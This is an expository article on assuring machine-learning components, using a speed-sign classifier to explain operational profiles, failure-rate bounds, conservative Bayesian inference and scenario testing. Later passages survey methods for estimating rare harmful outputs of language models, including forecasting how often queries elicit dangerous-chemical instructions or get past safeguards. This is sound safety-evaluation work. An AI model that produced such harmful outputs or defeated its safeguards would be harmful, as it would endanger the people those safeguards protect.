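# Assuring machine learning components: inferring global properties from local evidence

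## What assuring a learned component involves

Assurance means producing evidence and argument that a piece of engineering is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do it for brakes, railway signals and flight software, and increasingly for machine learning. A machine learning component, or ML component, is a trained model that performs one function inside a larger system. It might mark suspicious areas in a chest scan or identify road signs in images from a car's camera. A training algorithm fits the model to examples, so nobody has written down the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. The assurer therefore has to judge the model mostly from its behaviour, and can observe only a tiny part of the behaviour that matters.

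*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) was the first survey of methods for obtaining such evidence. It begins by contrasting a blurred photo from a smart camera, which the owner can simply delete, with comparable errors in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, which can cause irreversible harm. The journal version (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) links the term "assurance" to evidence that supports safety arguments, which are structured sets of claims that each rest on sub-claims or on evidence.

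### A road-sign classifier in a car

One example, similar to one in the survey, is a classifier that reads speed-limit signs on British roads. A camera behind the windscreen films the road. Another program cuts out anything sign-shaped and scales it to a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels. The classifier then assigns the image to one of eight classes: 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, end of limit, or not a speed sign. The car shows the driver the result and may also use it to limit its speed.

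Functions like this are now ordinary equipment. The EU has required speed assistance in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024, under the timetable that the European Commission (2021) set out when it proposed the technical rules. Those rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021), require among other things that the system determine the limit on a numerical sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. Manufacturers may combine the camera with an electronic map, which can compensate for the classifier's errors or, if out of date, introduce new ones, so a score for the whole system does not measure how well the classifier performs on its own.

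### What a learned model lacks

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares machine learning with a program that computes taxes to show what machine learning lacks. One part of the tax program works out the adjusted gross income, another works out the deductions, and a third writes the return. Each part has a specification, which states the correct output for any given input. A program that got 98% of returns right would count as broken. When a return is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty part by checking whether each part produced the correct output for the inputs it received. If every part meets its specification, then in principle the whole program does too, so engineers can draw conclusions about a large program by checking its parts.

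Part of the difficulty with the sign classifier is telling whether a single answer is right, though most people will agree that a given photograph shows a 50 sign. A further difficulty is that nobody has a rule that decides, for any array of pixels, whether it depicts a 50 sign. As Kästner and colleagues point out, developers turn to machine learning precisely because they lack such a rule. So they judge the model by its accuracy over examples and expect it to be wrong now and then. A wrong answer lowers the score, but it does not show that anyone made a mistake in building the model.

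The model's internal parts do not help either, because no requirement attaches to any one layer or weight of a neural network. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that where an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot turn its requirements into low-level ones, the small statements that a programmer implements and a tester checks one at a time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the consequence for a safety argument. A developer can trace a requirement such as "recognise 30 signs partly hidden by branches" to training images and test cases, but not to the elements of the model that deal with branches. The developer can therefore show that individual examples are covered, but not that the general case is. As partial remedies, the same document suggests tracing more tests to the requirement or narrowing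 the requirement to cases the model can handle. Narrowing it increases confidence but makes the component less useful.

Code coverage, the standard measure of how thoroughly testers have exercised a program, fails for a similar reason. In ordinary software, different inputs take different branches through the code, so the share of branches tested roughly measures how much of the program's behaviour the testers have seen. But a typical neural network runs much the same arithmetic for every image. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that high branch coverage of the code for a neuron's activation function reveals little, if anything, about how the trained network behaves.

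Splitting a task among several models may not restore the tax program's advantages. Kästner and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nushi and colleagues that illustrates the problem. In an image-captioning system, one model detected objects, a second wrote 500 candidate sentences and a third picked the best. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and now featured a person wearing glasses.

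Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, since most real specifications are informal and many are never written down. Still, two engineers who disagree about what a tax module should do can write the specification, which the makers of the sign classifier cannot do.

Exhaustive testing is also infeasible. Each image has 65,536 pixels with 256 possible grey levels, so the classifier accepts about 10^157,826 different images.

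### The lifecycle and four sets of inputs

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of an ML component into four stages. In data management, developers collect and label examples, create artificial ones where real ones are scarce, and set aside a verification set that is not used in training. In model learning, they choose a type of model and fit it to the training data. In model verification, testers measure the error on the verification set and analysts may prove formal properties. If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. In model deployment, engineers build the model into the car, monitor it and update it. The 2021 version describes the process as a spiral because teams repeat the stages.

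The survey also distinguishes four sets of inputs, each of which calls for its own evidence:

- The input domain contains everything the software can accept. For the sign classifier that is any grey image of the right size, television static included.
- The operational domain contains the inputs to expect in the intended use, such as a 40 sign at dusk, or the same sign with a fly on the camera lens.
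- The failure domain contains inputs that arrive when something else in the system has broken. A cracked lens belongs here, whereas the fly does not, because the fly is part of the environment and the crack is a state of the system.
- The adversarial domain contains inputs from an attacker, for instance an image of a 30 sign with changes too small for a person to notice that make the classifier answer 60.

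The sets overlap, as the 2021 version makes explicit. The operational domain is also very hard to define, because it occupies a thin and irregular part of the input domain and nobody has a formula for its boundary.

A claim may cover only some of these inputs. The European Commission requires sign recognition only when the sign is not significantly damaged or covered, and when fog, heavy rain or snow does not affect its visibility. Cars also drive in fog, heavy rain and snow, so these conditions are part of the operational domain even though the approved claim does not cover them. If a sensor is blocked, the system does not have to read the sign, but it must show the driver a failure signal once it detects the obstruction.

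### Conditions, frequencies and failures

Engineers record the conditions in which a system should work as its operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023), following the automotive standard SAE J3016, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of weather, place and time of day. The sign classifier's ODD might be public roads in Great Britain, day or night, without fog, heavy rain or snow. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer has to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If the evidence falls short, the developer may have to restrict the conditions further.

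An ODD lists conditions without their frequencies. The operational profile supplies those: it is the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this notion from traditional software reliability and uses it to define a probability of failure. Adapted to a classifier, the formula is

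failure probability = Σ P(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and e(x) is 1 if the component errs on x and 0 if it does not. In words, it is the chance that the component errs on an input drawn at random from the operational profile. Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer was an error. Zhao calls that procedure the oracle and warns that it can be wrong too, for example when a human labeller misreads a photograph.

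Assessors can't compute this sum image by image, so they group the inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, splits the demands on a system into disjoint groups of similar difficulty and writes the operational profile as the list of the groups' probabilities. For the sign classifier, the natural groups are slices, which are named parts of the operating context such as night driving in rain. To get the failure probability, assessors multiply each slice's share of use by its error rate and add up the results.

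Suppose the classifier errs on 0.5% of images by day and 3% at night. A commuter who sees a tenth of her signs at night has a failure probability of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.75%. For a night-shift worker who sees 40% of his signs at night, it is 1.5%, twice as high with the same software. Zhao concludes that reliability depends on how people use the software as well as on the software itself. An operating context therefore has to include how often each condition occurs as well as a list of the conditions.

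Counting faults is no substitute for estimating this probability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

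### From local evidence to global claims

Local evidence is a finding about one input, one small region of inputs, one decision or one set of conditions. The assurer of the sign classifier might have the classifier's answers on 10,000 test photographs, or a proof that no change of two grey levels per pixel alters the answer for one photograph. They might also have an explanation that traces one decision to the digits and the red ring, results from a trial with artificial fog, or a year's records from cars in Yorkshire. The assurer can collect only local evidence, but the safety argument has to establish a global property, which is a statement about the model's behaviour over all inputs or over the whole distribution of inputs in use.

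"The classifier is reliable" could express at least four global claims. An example can separate them. A driver meets 1,000 signs equally often, 900 by day and 100 at night, and the camera takes 100 images of each sign. The limits below are invented.

- Every input: the classifier misreads no image at all.
- The average input in use: it misreads at most 1% of all images.
- Most inputs: for at least 99% of the signs, it misreads no more than 1% of the images of that sign.
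- Every slice: it misreads at most 3% of the day images and at most 3% of the night images.

Now compare three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | All images of 5 night signs | 20 images each of 40 signs (36 day, 4 night) | All images of 10 signs (9 day, 1 night) and one image of every other sign |
| All images misread (limit 1%) | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.99%, fails |
| Signs with at most 1% misread (at least 99%) | 99.5% | 96%, fails | 99% |
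| Worst slice (limit 3%) | 5% at night, fails | 0.8% | 1.99% |

Each model fails a different one of the last three claims and satisfies the other two. None satisfies the claim about every input. The best model depends on how the car uses the answer. If the car combines many images before it displays a limit, Model B's scattered errors may cancel out, but Model A will still get the same five signs wrong every night.

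Some of these claims imply others. If the classifier is right on every input in use, the other three claims follow. But these implications hold only between claims about the same property. A classifier that answers "50" to everything is perfectly stable, since noise cannot change its answer, but it is wrong about most signs. An error limit that holds in every slice also holds on average, because the average error rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst slice. It still holds when the frequencies of the slices change, as long as the error rates within them do not. A limit on the average alone can fail when the frequencies change. Model A's overall error rate, for example, rises above 1% once night driving exceeds 20% of use. The weakness of slice claims is that someone has to choose the slices. If the five bad signs had been electronic ones and the assessors had only separated day from night,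 they might have wrongly attributed the errors to darkness.

The European rules combine two of the four, a claim about the average and a claim about every slice, both measured by distance. The system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance driven and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads.

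The choice of unit matters a great deal. In 2026 the British firm Thatcham Research drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles and scored them both by distance and by event, an event being a change of speed limit. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that an MG ZS showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, enough to meet the European figure, but at only 74.3% of the changes. A Tesla Model Y scored nearly 98% by distance and 82.6% by event, and a BMW i5 scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Such gaps can arise when the errors fall on short stretches of road. On a 100-kilometre drive with 90 kilometres of motorway and ten villages of one kilometre each, a system that gets the limit wrong in three villages is right for 97% of the distance but for only 8 of the 11 limits, or 73%. Three cars are a small sample, and the scores describe whole systems,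 maps included. But all three cars scored lower by event than by distance, and the event score is surely more relevant to a driver entering a village.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, now scores both. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) also specifies the mix of driving. The test route covers at least 2,000 kilometres in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance after sunset. In each country, 5 to 10% of the distance is on urban roads, 20 to 30% on interurban roads and at least 60% on highways. This mix is in effect an operational profile. It is very different from the profile of someone who drives only in a city, since urban driving contributes at most a tenth of the distance score.

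Every error counts equally in all these figures, however severe it is. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, and the BMW by much more. An assessor can restate any of the four claims with errors weighted by severity, and probably should do so for a safety argument.

### Four problems the survey left open

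The survey lists open problems by stage, including ten under model learning, labelled ML01 to ML10. Four of the ten concern the step from particular findings to a claim about use. The 2021 version keeps all four under the same labels but does not rank them, on the grounds that their importance depends on the operating context.

ML02 is "multi-objective performance evaluation at run-time". The sign classifier can miss a real sign or report one that isn't there, and a stricter threshold reduces false reports but increases misses. Designers can choose a balance using tools such as the ROC curve, which plots the rate of true detections against the rate of false ones. But they choose it at training time, and the right balance outside a school in the morning may be wrong on an empty motorway. Ashmore and colleagues considered it unfeasible to settle such trade-offs in advance for changing environments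 and several objectives, and they knew of no general way to defer the decision until run-time.

ML05 is "decoupling the effects of perturbations in the input space". A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct output unchanged, such as fog, blur or added noise. The survey gives two reasons why nobody could tell how much each perturbation adds to the error. Developers report a single aggregated error, which conceals the contribution of each kind of change, and safety-critical systems mostly work in complex, open environments. On a real road, fog tends to come with poor light and a wet lens, so the assessor rarely sees any of them alone.

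ML07, "identifying similarity in operational contexts", arose from the reuse of models. In transfer learning, developers adapt a model trained for one setting to another, which works if the two settings are similar enough. The survey found no meaningful measure of "similar enough" for inputs with very many dimensions. This gap also affects assurance evidence, which can move with the model only if the assumptions behind it still hold in the new setting. A year of good results in Britain may or may not be strong evidence that the model will work in Ireland, where the speed signs look similar but use kilometres per hour.

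The survey posed ML10, "inferring global model properties from local cases", as a problem about explanations. Methods existed for explaining a single decision after the fact, for instance by showing which pixels led the classifier to answer 30, but not for explaining a complex model as a whole in terms useful to people. The survey found no systematic way to infer properties of the model from explanations of single decisions, so developers could not use explanations to correct the model's errors at a global level.

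Inferring global properties from local evidence has been treated as an interpretability problem, but testing and formal verification require the same inference. A tester whose model has answered correctly on 10,000 images wants to know how it will perform on the next ten million. If the test images are a random sample of the operational profile, statistics can support a claim about average performance, but not about every input. An analyst may prove that the model's answer is stable around each of 500 photographs, but the proof doesn't cover the images that lie between them or show how often drivers encounter those images.

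## Estimating a failure rate from test cases

A limit on the sign classifier's average failure probability is the easiest global claim to support with local evidence, because a random sample of test images is enough. The assessor can make a stronger claim with more tests and a sample that is closer to random.

### Counting failures in a random sample

The assessor first fixes the operational profile. For the sign classifier, this means deciding how often drivers meet each kind of sign, in which light and weather, and on which roads. The assessor then draws test images at random from that distribution, runs the classifier on them and counts the errors. Because the sample may produce unusually few errors by chance, the assessor should report an upper bound on the failure probability, with a stated level of confidence.

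The simplest case is a test without a single failure. Let p be the failure probability, and suppose the tests are independent of each other. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)^n.

If the failure probability p is 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,995 tests has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and the chance is smaller for any larger p. So an assessor who sees 2,995 passes in a row can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. For 99% confidence, the number of tests is about 4.6/p. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) also gives about 4,600 failure-free tests for 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 for 1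 in 10,000 at that confidence level.

An occasional failure makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it. With one failure, the assessor needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the classifier misreads 75 out of 10,000 images, the best estimate is 0.75% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.9%. A few thousand images are enough to estimate the failure rate of a component that errs about once in a hundred images. A claim about every slice requires more images, because each slice needs its own sample.

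*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what the 95% means. If the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, because the calculation leaves out how likely the component was, before testing, to have a failure rate that high.

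### The limit for life-critical systems

The number of tests needed to estimate a failure rate p grows in proportion to 1/p, and it becomes impractically large for the most demanding applications. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Life-critical systems such as flight controls typically have to keep the probability of failure between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for missions of one to ten hours. A system that just meets 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1,141,550 years on average. With ten copies, the average wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. A single failure is also too few for a precise estimate.

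Extrapolating from the bugs developers have already fixed may not shorten the wait to a practical length. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

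Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly under test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days. The sign classifier partly fits this exception, since a computer can classify images far faster than a car encounters signs. But testers also have to check each answer, as Butler and Finelli point out. For photographs, this requires correct labels, and bounding the failure rate at 10^-9 per image would take about three billion of them.

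No one would demand a failure rate of 10^-9 from a speed-limit display, but whole vehicles do have to meet very low rates. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, according to data used in a well-known RAND Corporation study. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does at least as well, its maker needs 3/p, or 275 million, miles without a fatality. No maker can drive that far before launch, and the earlier miles may no longer count after a substantial change to the software.

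### Adding what the assessor already knows

Bayesian inference lets engineers include what they knew before the test, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. The assessor describes their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. But with few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution over every possible failure rate. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may bring in optimistic assumptions that the assessor never intended.

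Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to vehicles. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate, which is above zero because tyres burst even on a perfectly controlled car. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. CBI uses whichever prior gives the lowest posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most p.

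If the test produced no failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. It places the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, where a clean record is least likely. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

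In the worked example, the claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10^-8 fatal events per mile, and the goal ε is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before the road test that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

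Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The 69 million miles of driving raise confidence from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1), which only slightly more than doubles the odds.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the prior confidence. The most promising is a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then find out what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults, and lower that figure somewhat to be cautious. Simulated driving can add to the prior confidence. None of this readily yields 90% confidence that a new kind of vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou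 and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles is still an open problem. It is even harder to find them for a classifier with no verified backup.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however many failure-free miles are driven, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is any lower. A single failure greatly increases the mileage required. For a claim of 4.12 × 10^-9, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 190 million miles without a fatality, by the formula above, but 3.88 billion with one. Under a uniform prior, the requirement with one fatality is 1.15 billion. The mileage rises so sharply because the least favourable prior changes with the evidence. After a fatality, it moves the probability θ from ε down to the minimum rate, which the example sets at 10^-15. A vehicle that good would almost never have a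 fatality, so the fatality becomes strong evidence that the vehicle is a bad one.

### How the estimate goes wrong

All these figures are valid only if the tests come from the operational profile. Littlewood describes the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was tested intensively. The tests were not representative of real demands, so they could not support a direct claim about reliability. The experts agreed that the evidence as a whole justified a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, not the 10^-4 that the plant's safety case originally required. The assessors of a sign classifier can correct for the wrong mix of day and night images by weighting the slices. They cannot correct for a condition that is missing altogether, because even 30,000 flawless tests by day put no limit on the error rate at night.

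Independence is harder to check. Suppose testers film 30 signs, take 100 frames of each, and the classifier reads all 3,000 frames correctly. If the frames count as independent tests, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the classifier tends to read a sign either correctly in every frame or wrongly in every frame, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests, which support a bound of 9.5%. Counting each encounter with a sign as one test removes this problem, but the tests may still be linked in other ways, for example because they were filmed during a week of the same weather.

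*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to cover doubt about whether tests are independent. The model adds one unknown, the probability that a failure directly follows another failure. If this equals the overall failure probability, the tests are independent, and if it is higher, failures cluster. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure and the engineering goal is a failure probability of 10^-5. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim a bound of 4.7 × 10^-5 with 99% confidence. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to failures clustering, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

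This happens because the assessor has not ruled out the most pessimistic hypothesis, which is that the tests are perfectly correlated. Each test would then repeat the first result, so a bad system that passed once would keep passing. A good system with a small failure rate would eventually fail if its tests were not perfectly correlated. Beyond some point, therefore, further passes favour the bad system over the good one, and confidence falls. A few failures can raise confidence, because perfectly correlated tests cannot produce both passes and failures. A factor of 2,000 is the worst case, and few assessors would seriously believe in perfect correlation. But to exclude it they need evidence other than a longer run of the same tests.

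Wrong labels can make the failure count too high or too low. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 tests. Testers usually notice these false failures because they recheck images where the classifier and the label disagree. They seldom recheck images where the two agree, so they can miss failures in which the labeller and the classifier both misread a blurred 30 as a 50, and the estimated failure rate is then too low. Salako and Zhao list such undetected failures among the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. If labellers share half of the classifier's errors, 3,000 apparent passes support a bound on the failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Failure records from service also omit some failures, because drivers do not report every misread sign.

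The last common mistake is to reuse the same test set after retraining. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free tests since then, because a bad fix can make the program worse by any amount. This matters even more for a neural network, because retraining may change every weight. Reusing the test set also makes it more likely that some version passes by chance. If 20 retrained versions each have a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000, any one of them has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and a developer who ships that one cannot claim 95% confidence. A fresh sample solves the problem but takes as much work to collect as the first. Some of the old evidence may still count if the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse, and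 a form of CBI covers that case.

### Random and scenario-based testing

Most driving is uneventful, so testing a vehicle by random driving is slow. Makers of autonomous vehicles mostly favour scenario-based testing, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into types of situation, such as another car cutting in on a wet motorway, and test selected cases of each type, often in a simulator. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues compares the two approaches using results from older research on software testing.

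Their model contains a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q in normal use. If testers find the fault, developers remove it completely. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^t, because the fault survives only if every test misses it. In scenario-based testing, the fault survives if the tests in every scenario miss it, so the result depends on how testers divide the tests among scenarios.

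In a hypothetical example, testers of the sign classifier divide 2,000 tests equally among 20 scenarios, so each scenario gets 100. The fault makes the classifier misread 2% of the images in one scenario and none in the others.

| Share of use that the faulty scenario makes up | Failure probability q | Chance that random testing finds the fault | Chance that scenario-based testing finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
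| 0.5% | 0.01% | 18% | 87% |
| 40% | 0.8% | more than 99.9% | 87% |

Scenario-based testing does better if the fault lies in a situation that is rare in use, and random testing does better if the situation is common. The two do about equally well when the situation's share of use equals its share of the tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. In this example, though, the fault that random testing tends to miss causes one failure in 10,000 uses, while the one that scenario-based testing misses 13% of the time causes one in 125. The model counts all failures alike, so the comparison would change if the rare failures were the deadly ones.

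Another weakness of scenario-based testing is that testers can cover every scenario on their list and still not know how often the vehicle will fail. To estimate that, they need each scenario's failure rate and its share of use, as with slices. If they picked the hardest cases within a scenario, they also have to correct for that choice.

Testing in a simulator adds the simulator's own error to the estimate. In an illustrative calculation by Zhao and colleagues, 500 test scenarios on the road produce 17 near misses (3.4%), and 2,000 in a simulator produce 45 (2.25%). The simulator fails their requirement that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other with 95% confidence. An improved simulator with 58 near misses (2.9%) passes. The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval describes only the simulator's rate.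 The 500 road scenarios alone leave the real rate anywhere between about 1.8% and 5%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator may pass because it happens to share the inaccuracy of a small road sample. If failures are rare, a road sample of this size will usually contain none, and passing the check is then much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test set

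The same arithmetic applies to language models on a larger scale. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average. Showing by random testing that the chance is no higher than this would take three million tests without a failure, and each answer would have to be judged harmful or not.

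*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the starting point for recent work on the problem. It estimates how often a small model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular rare token, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs. Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the rare output, then reweight them to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation methods fit a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and use it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Both types of method beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

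That ranking depended on how the methods were scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark, with tokens whose probabilities lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Wu and Hilton had established these probabilities by running more than four billion random inputs. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The original scoring had masked this because it first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The leading activation method overestimated. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalised underestimates heavily, which is probably right for a safety claim, the activation method scored best.

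Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved to full-size models and to behaviours that developers actually worry about, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. The researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future queries from a small test set. The procedure has four steps:

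1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of future queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

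For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 1.1% and the tenth highest is 0.06%. Their scores are −1.5 and −2.0, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer. Extending the line gives a score of −1.0 for the worst of 10,000 queries, which is a probability of 6.6%, and −0.5 for the worst of 100,000, which is 19%.

Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. In the misuse experiments, which mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on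 average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. In a smaller trial that sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the test data. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight. Their plots mostly support this within the range of their data, but the largest deployment they simulated was a thousand times the size of its test set, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The ten highest scores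 may also miss a rare kind of failure. If one query in 50,000 defeats the model's safeguards by a different route, a test set of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line will not reflect it. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people who are trying to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail.

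Measuring the elicitation probabilities itself takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that is a thousand times less likely under the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Because the comparison used 10,000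 plain samples per question, it is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities far below 10^-4. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Small rewordings of a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. The method finds the prompts that produce, say, the longest tenth of answers, generates similar prompts, keeps those that produce the longest tenth of the new answers, and so on. Multiplying the shares gives the overall probability, so two such stages followed by a final share of 20% give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers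 estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. However, the calculation requires a prompt distribution with a known mathematical form, so they built an artificial one from another model's vocabulary. They warn against reading the results as rates in actual use, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. OpenAI instead simulates realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that this approach becomes imprecise once the behaviour is rare enough. A developer who wants a figure for very rare behaviour in real use still has to extrapolate from realistic queries and rely on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

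## Combining local robustness estimates according to use

Random testing gives one pass or failure per photograph. An assessor can learn more from each labelled photograph by also testing slightly altered copies of it. A little noise does not turn a 50 sign into a 60, so the original label still applies to the copies. The results describe local robustness, the classifier's behaviour within a small distance of one image. They are evidence about the failure probability only if the assessor combines many of them and weights each by how often images of that kind occur in driving.

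### Two measures of local robustness

Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and γ the largest change allowed. Researchers usually measure the change by the pixel that changes most, so γ = 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 grey levels. Worst-case local robustness is

W(x) = 1 if f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance γ of x, and 0 otherwise.

An x′ that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example, and a single one makes W(x) zero. Probabilistic local robustness is

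R(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is random noise, drawn from a stated distribution and never larger than γ. If R(x) is 0.98, the classifier misreads 2% of the noisy copies.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys work on the second measure. Zhao argues that the worst case matters most when someone is attacking the system, and that elsewhere it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. Zhao's formula compares f(x′) with f(x) rather than with the correct label, so it measures only stability. A claim about failures needs the correct label, as in the formulas above.

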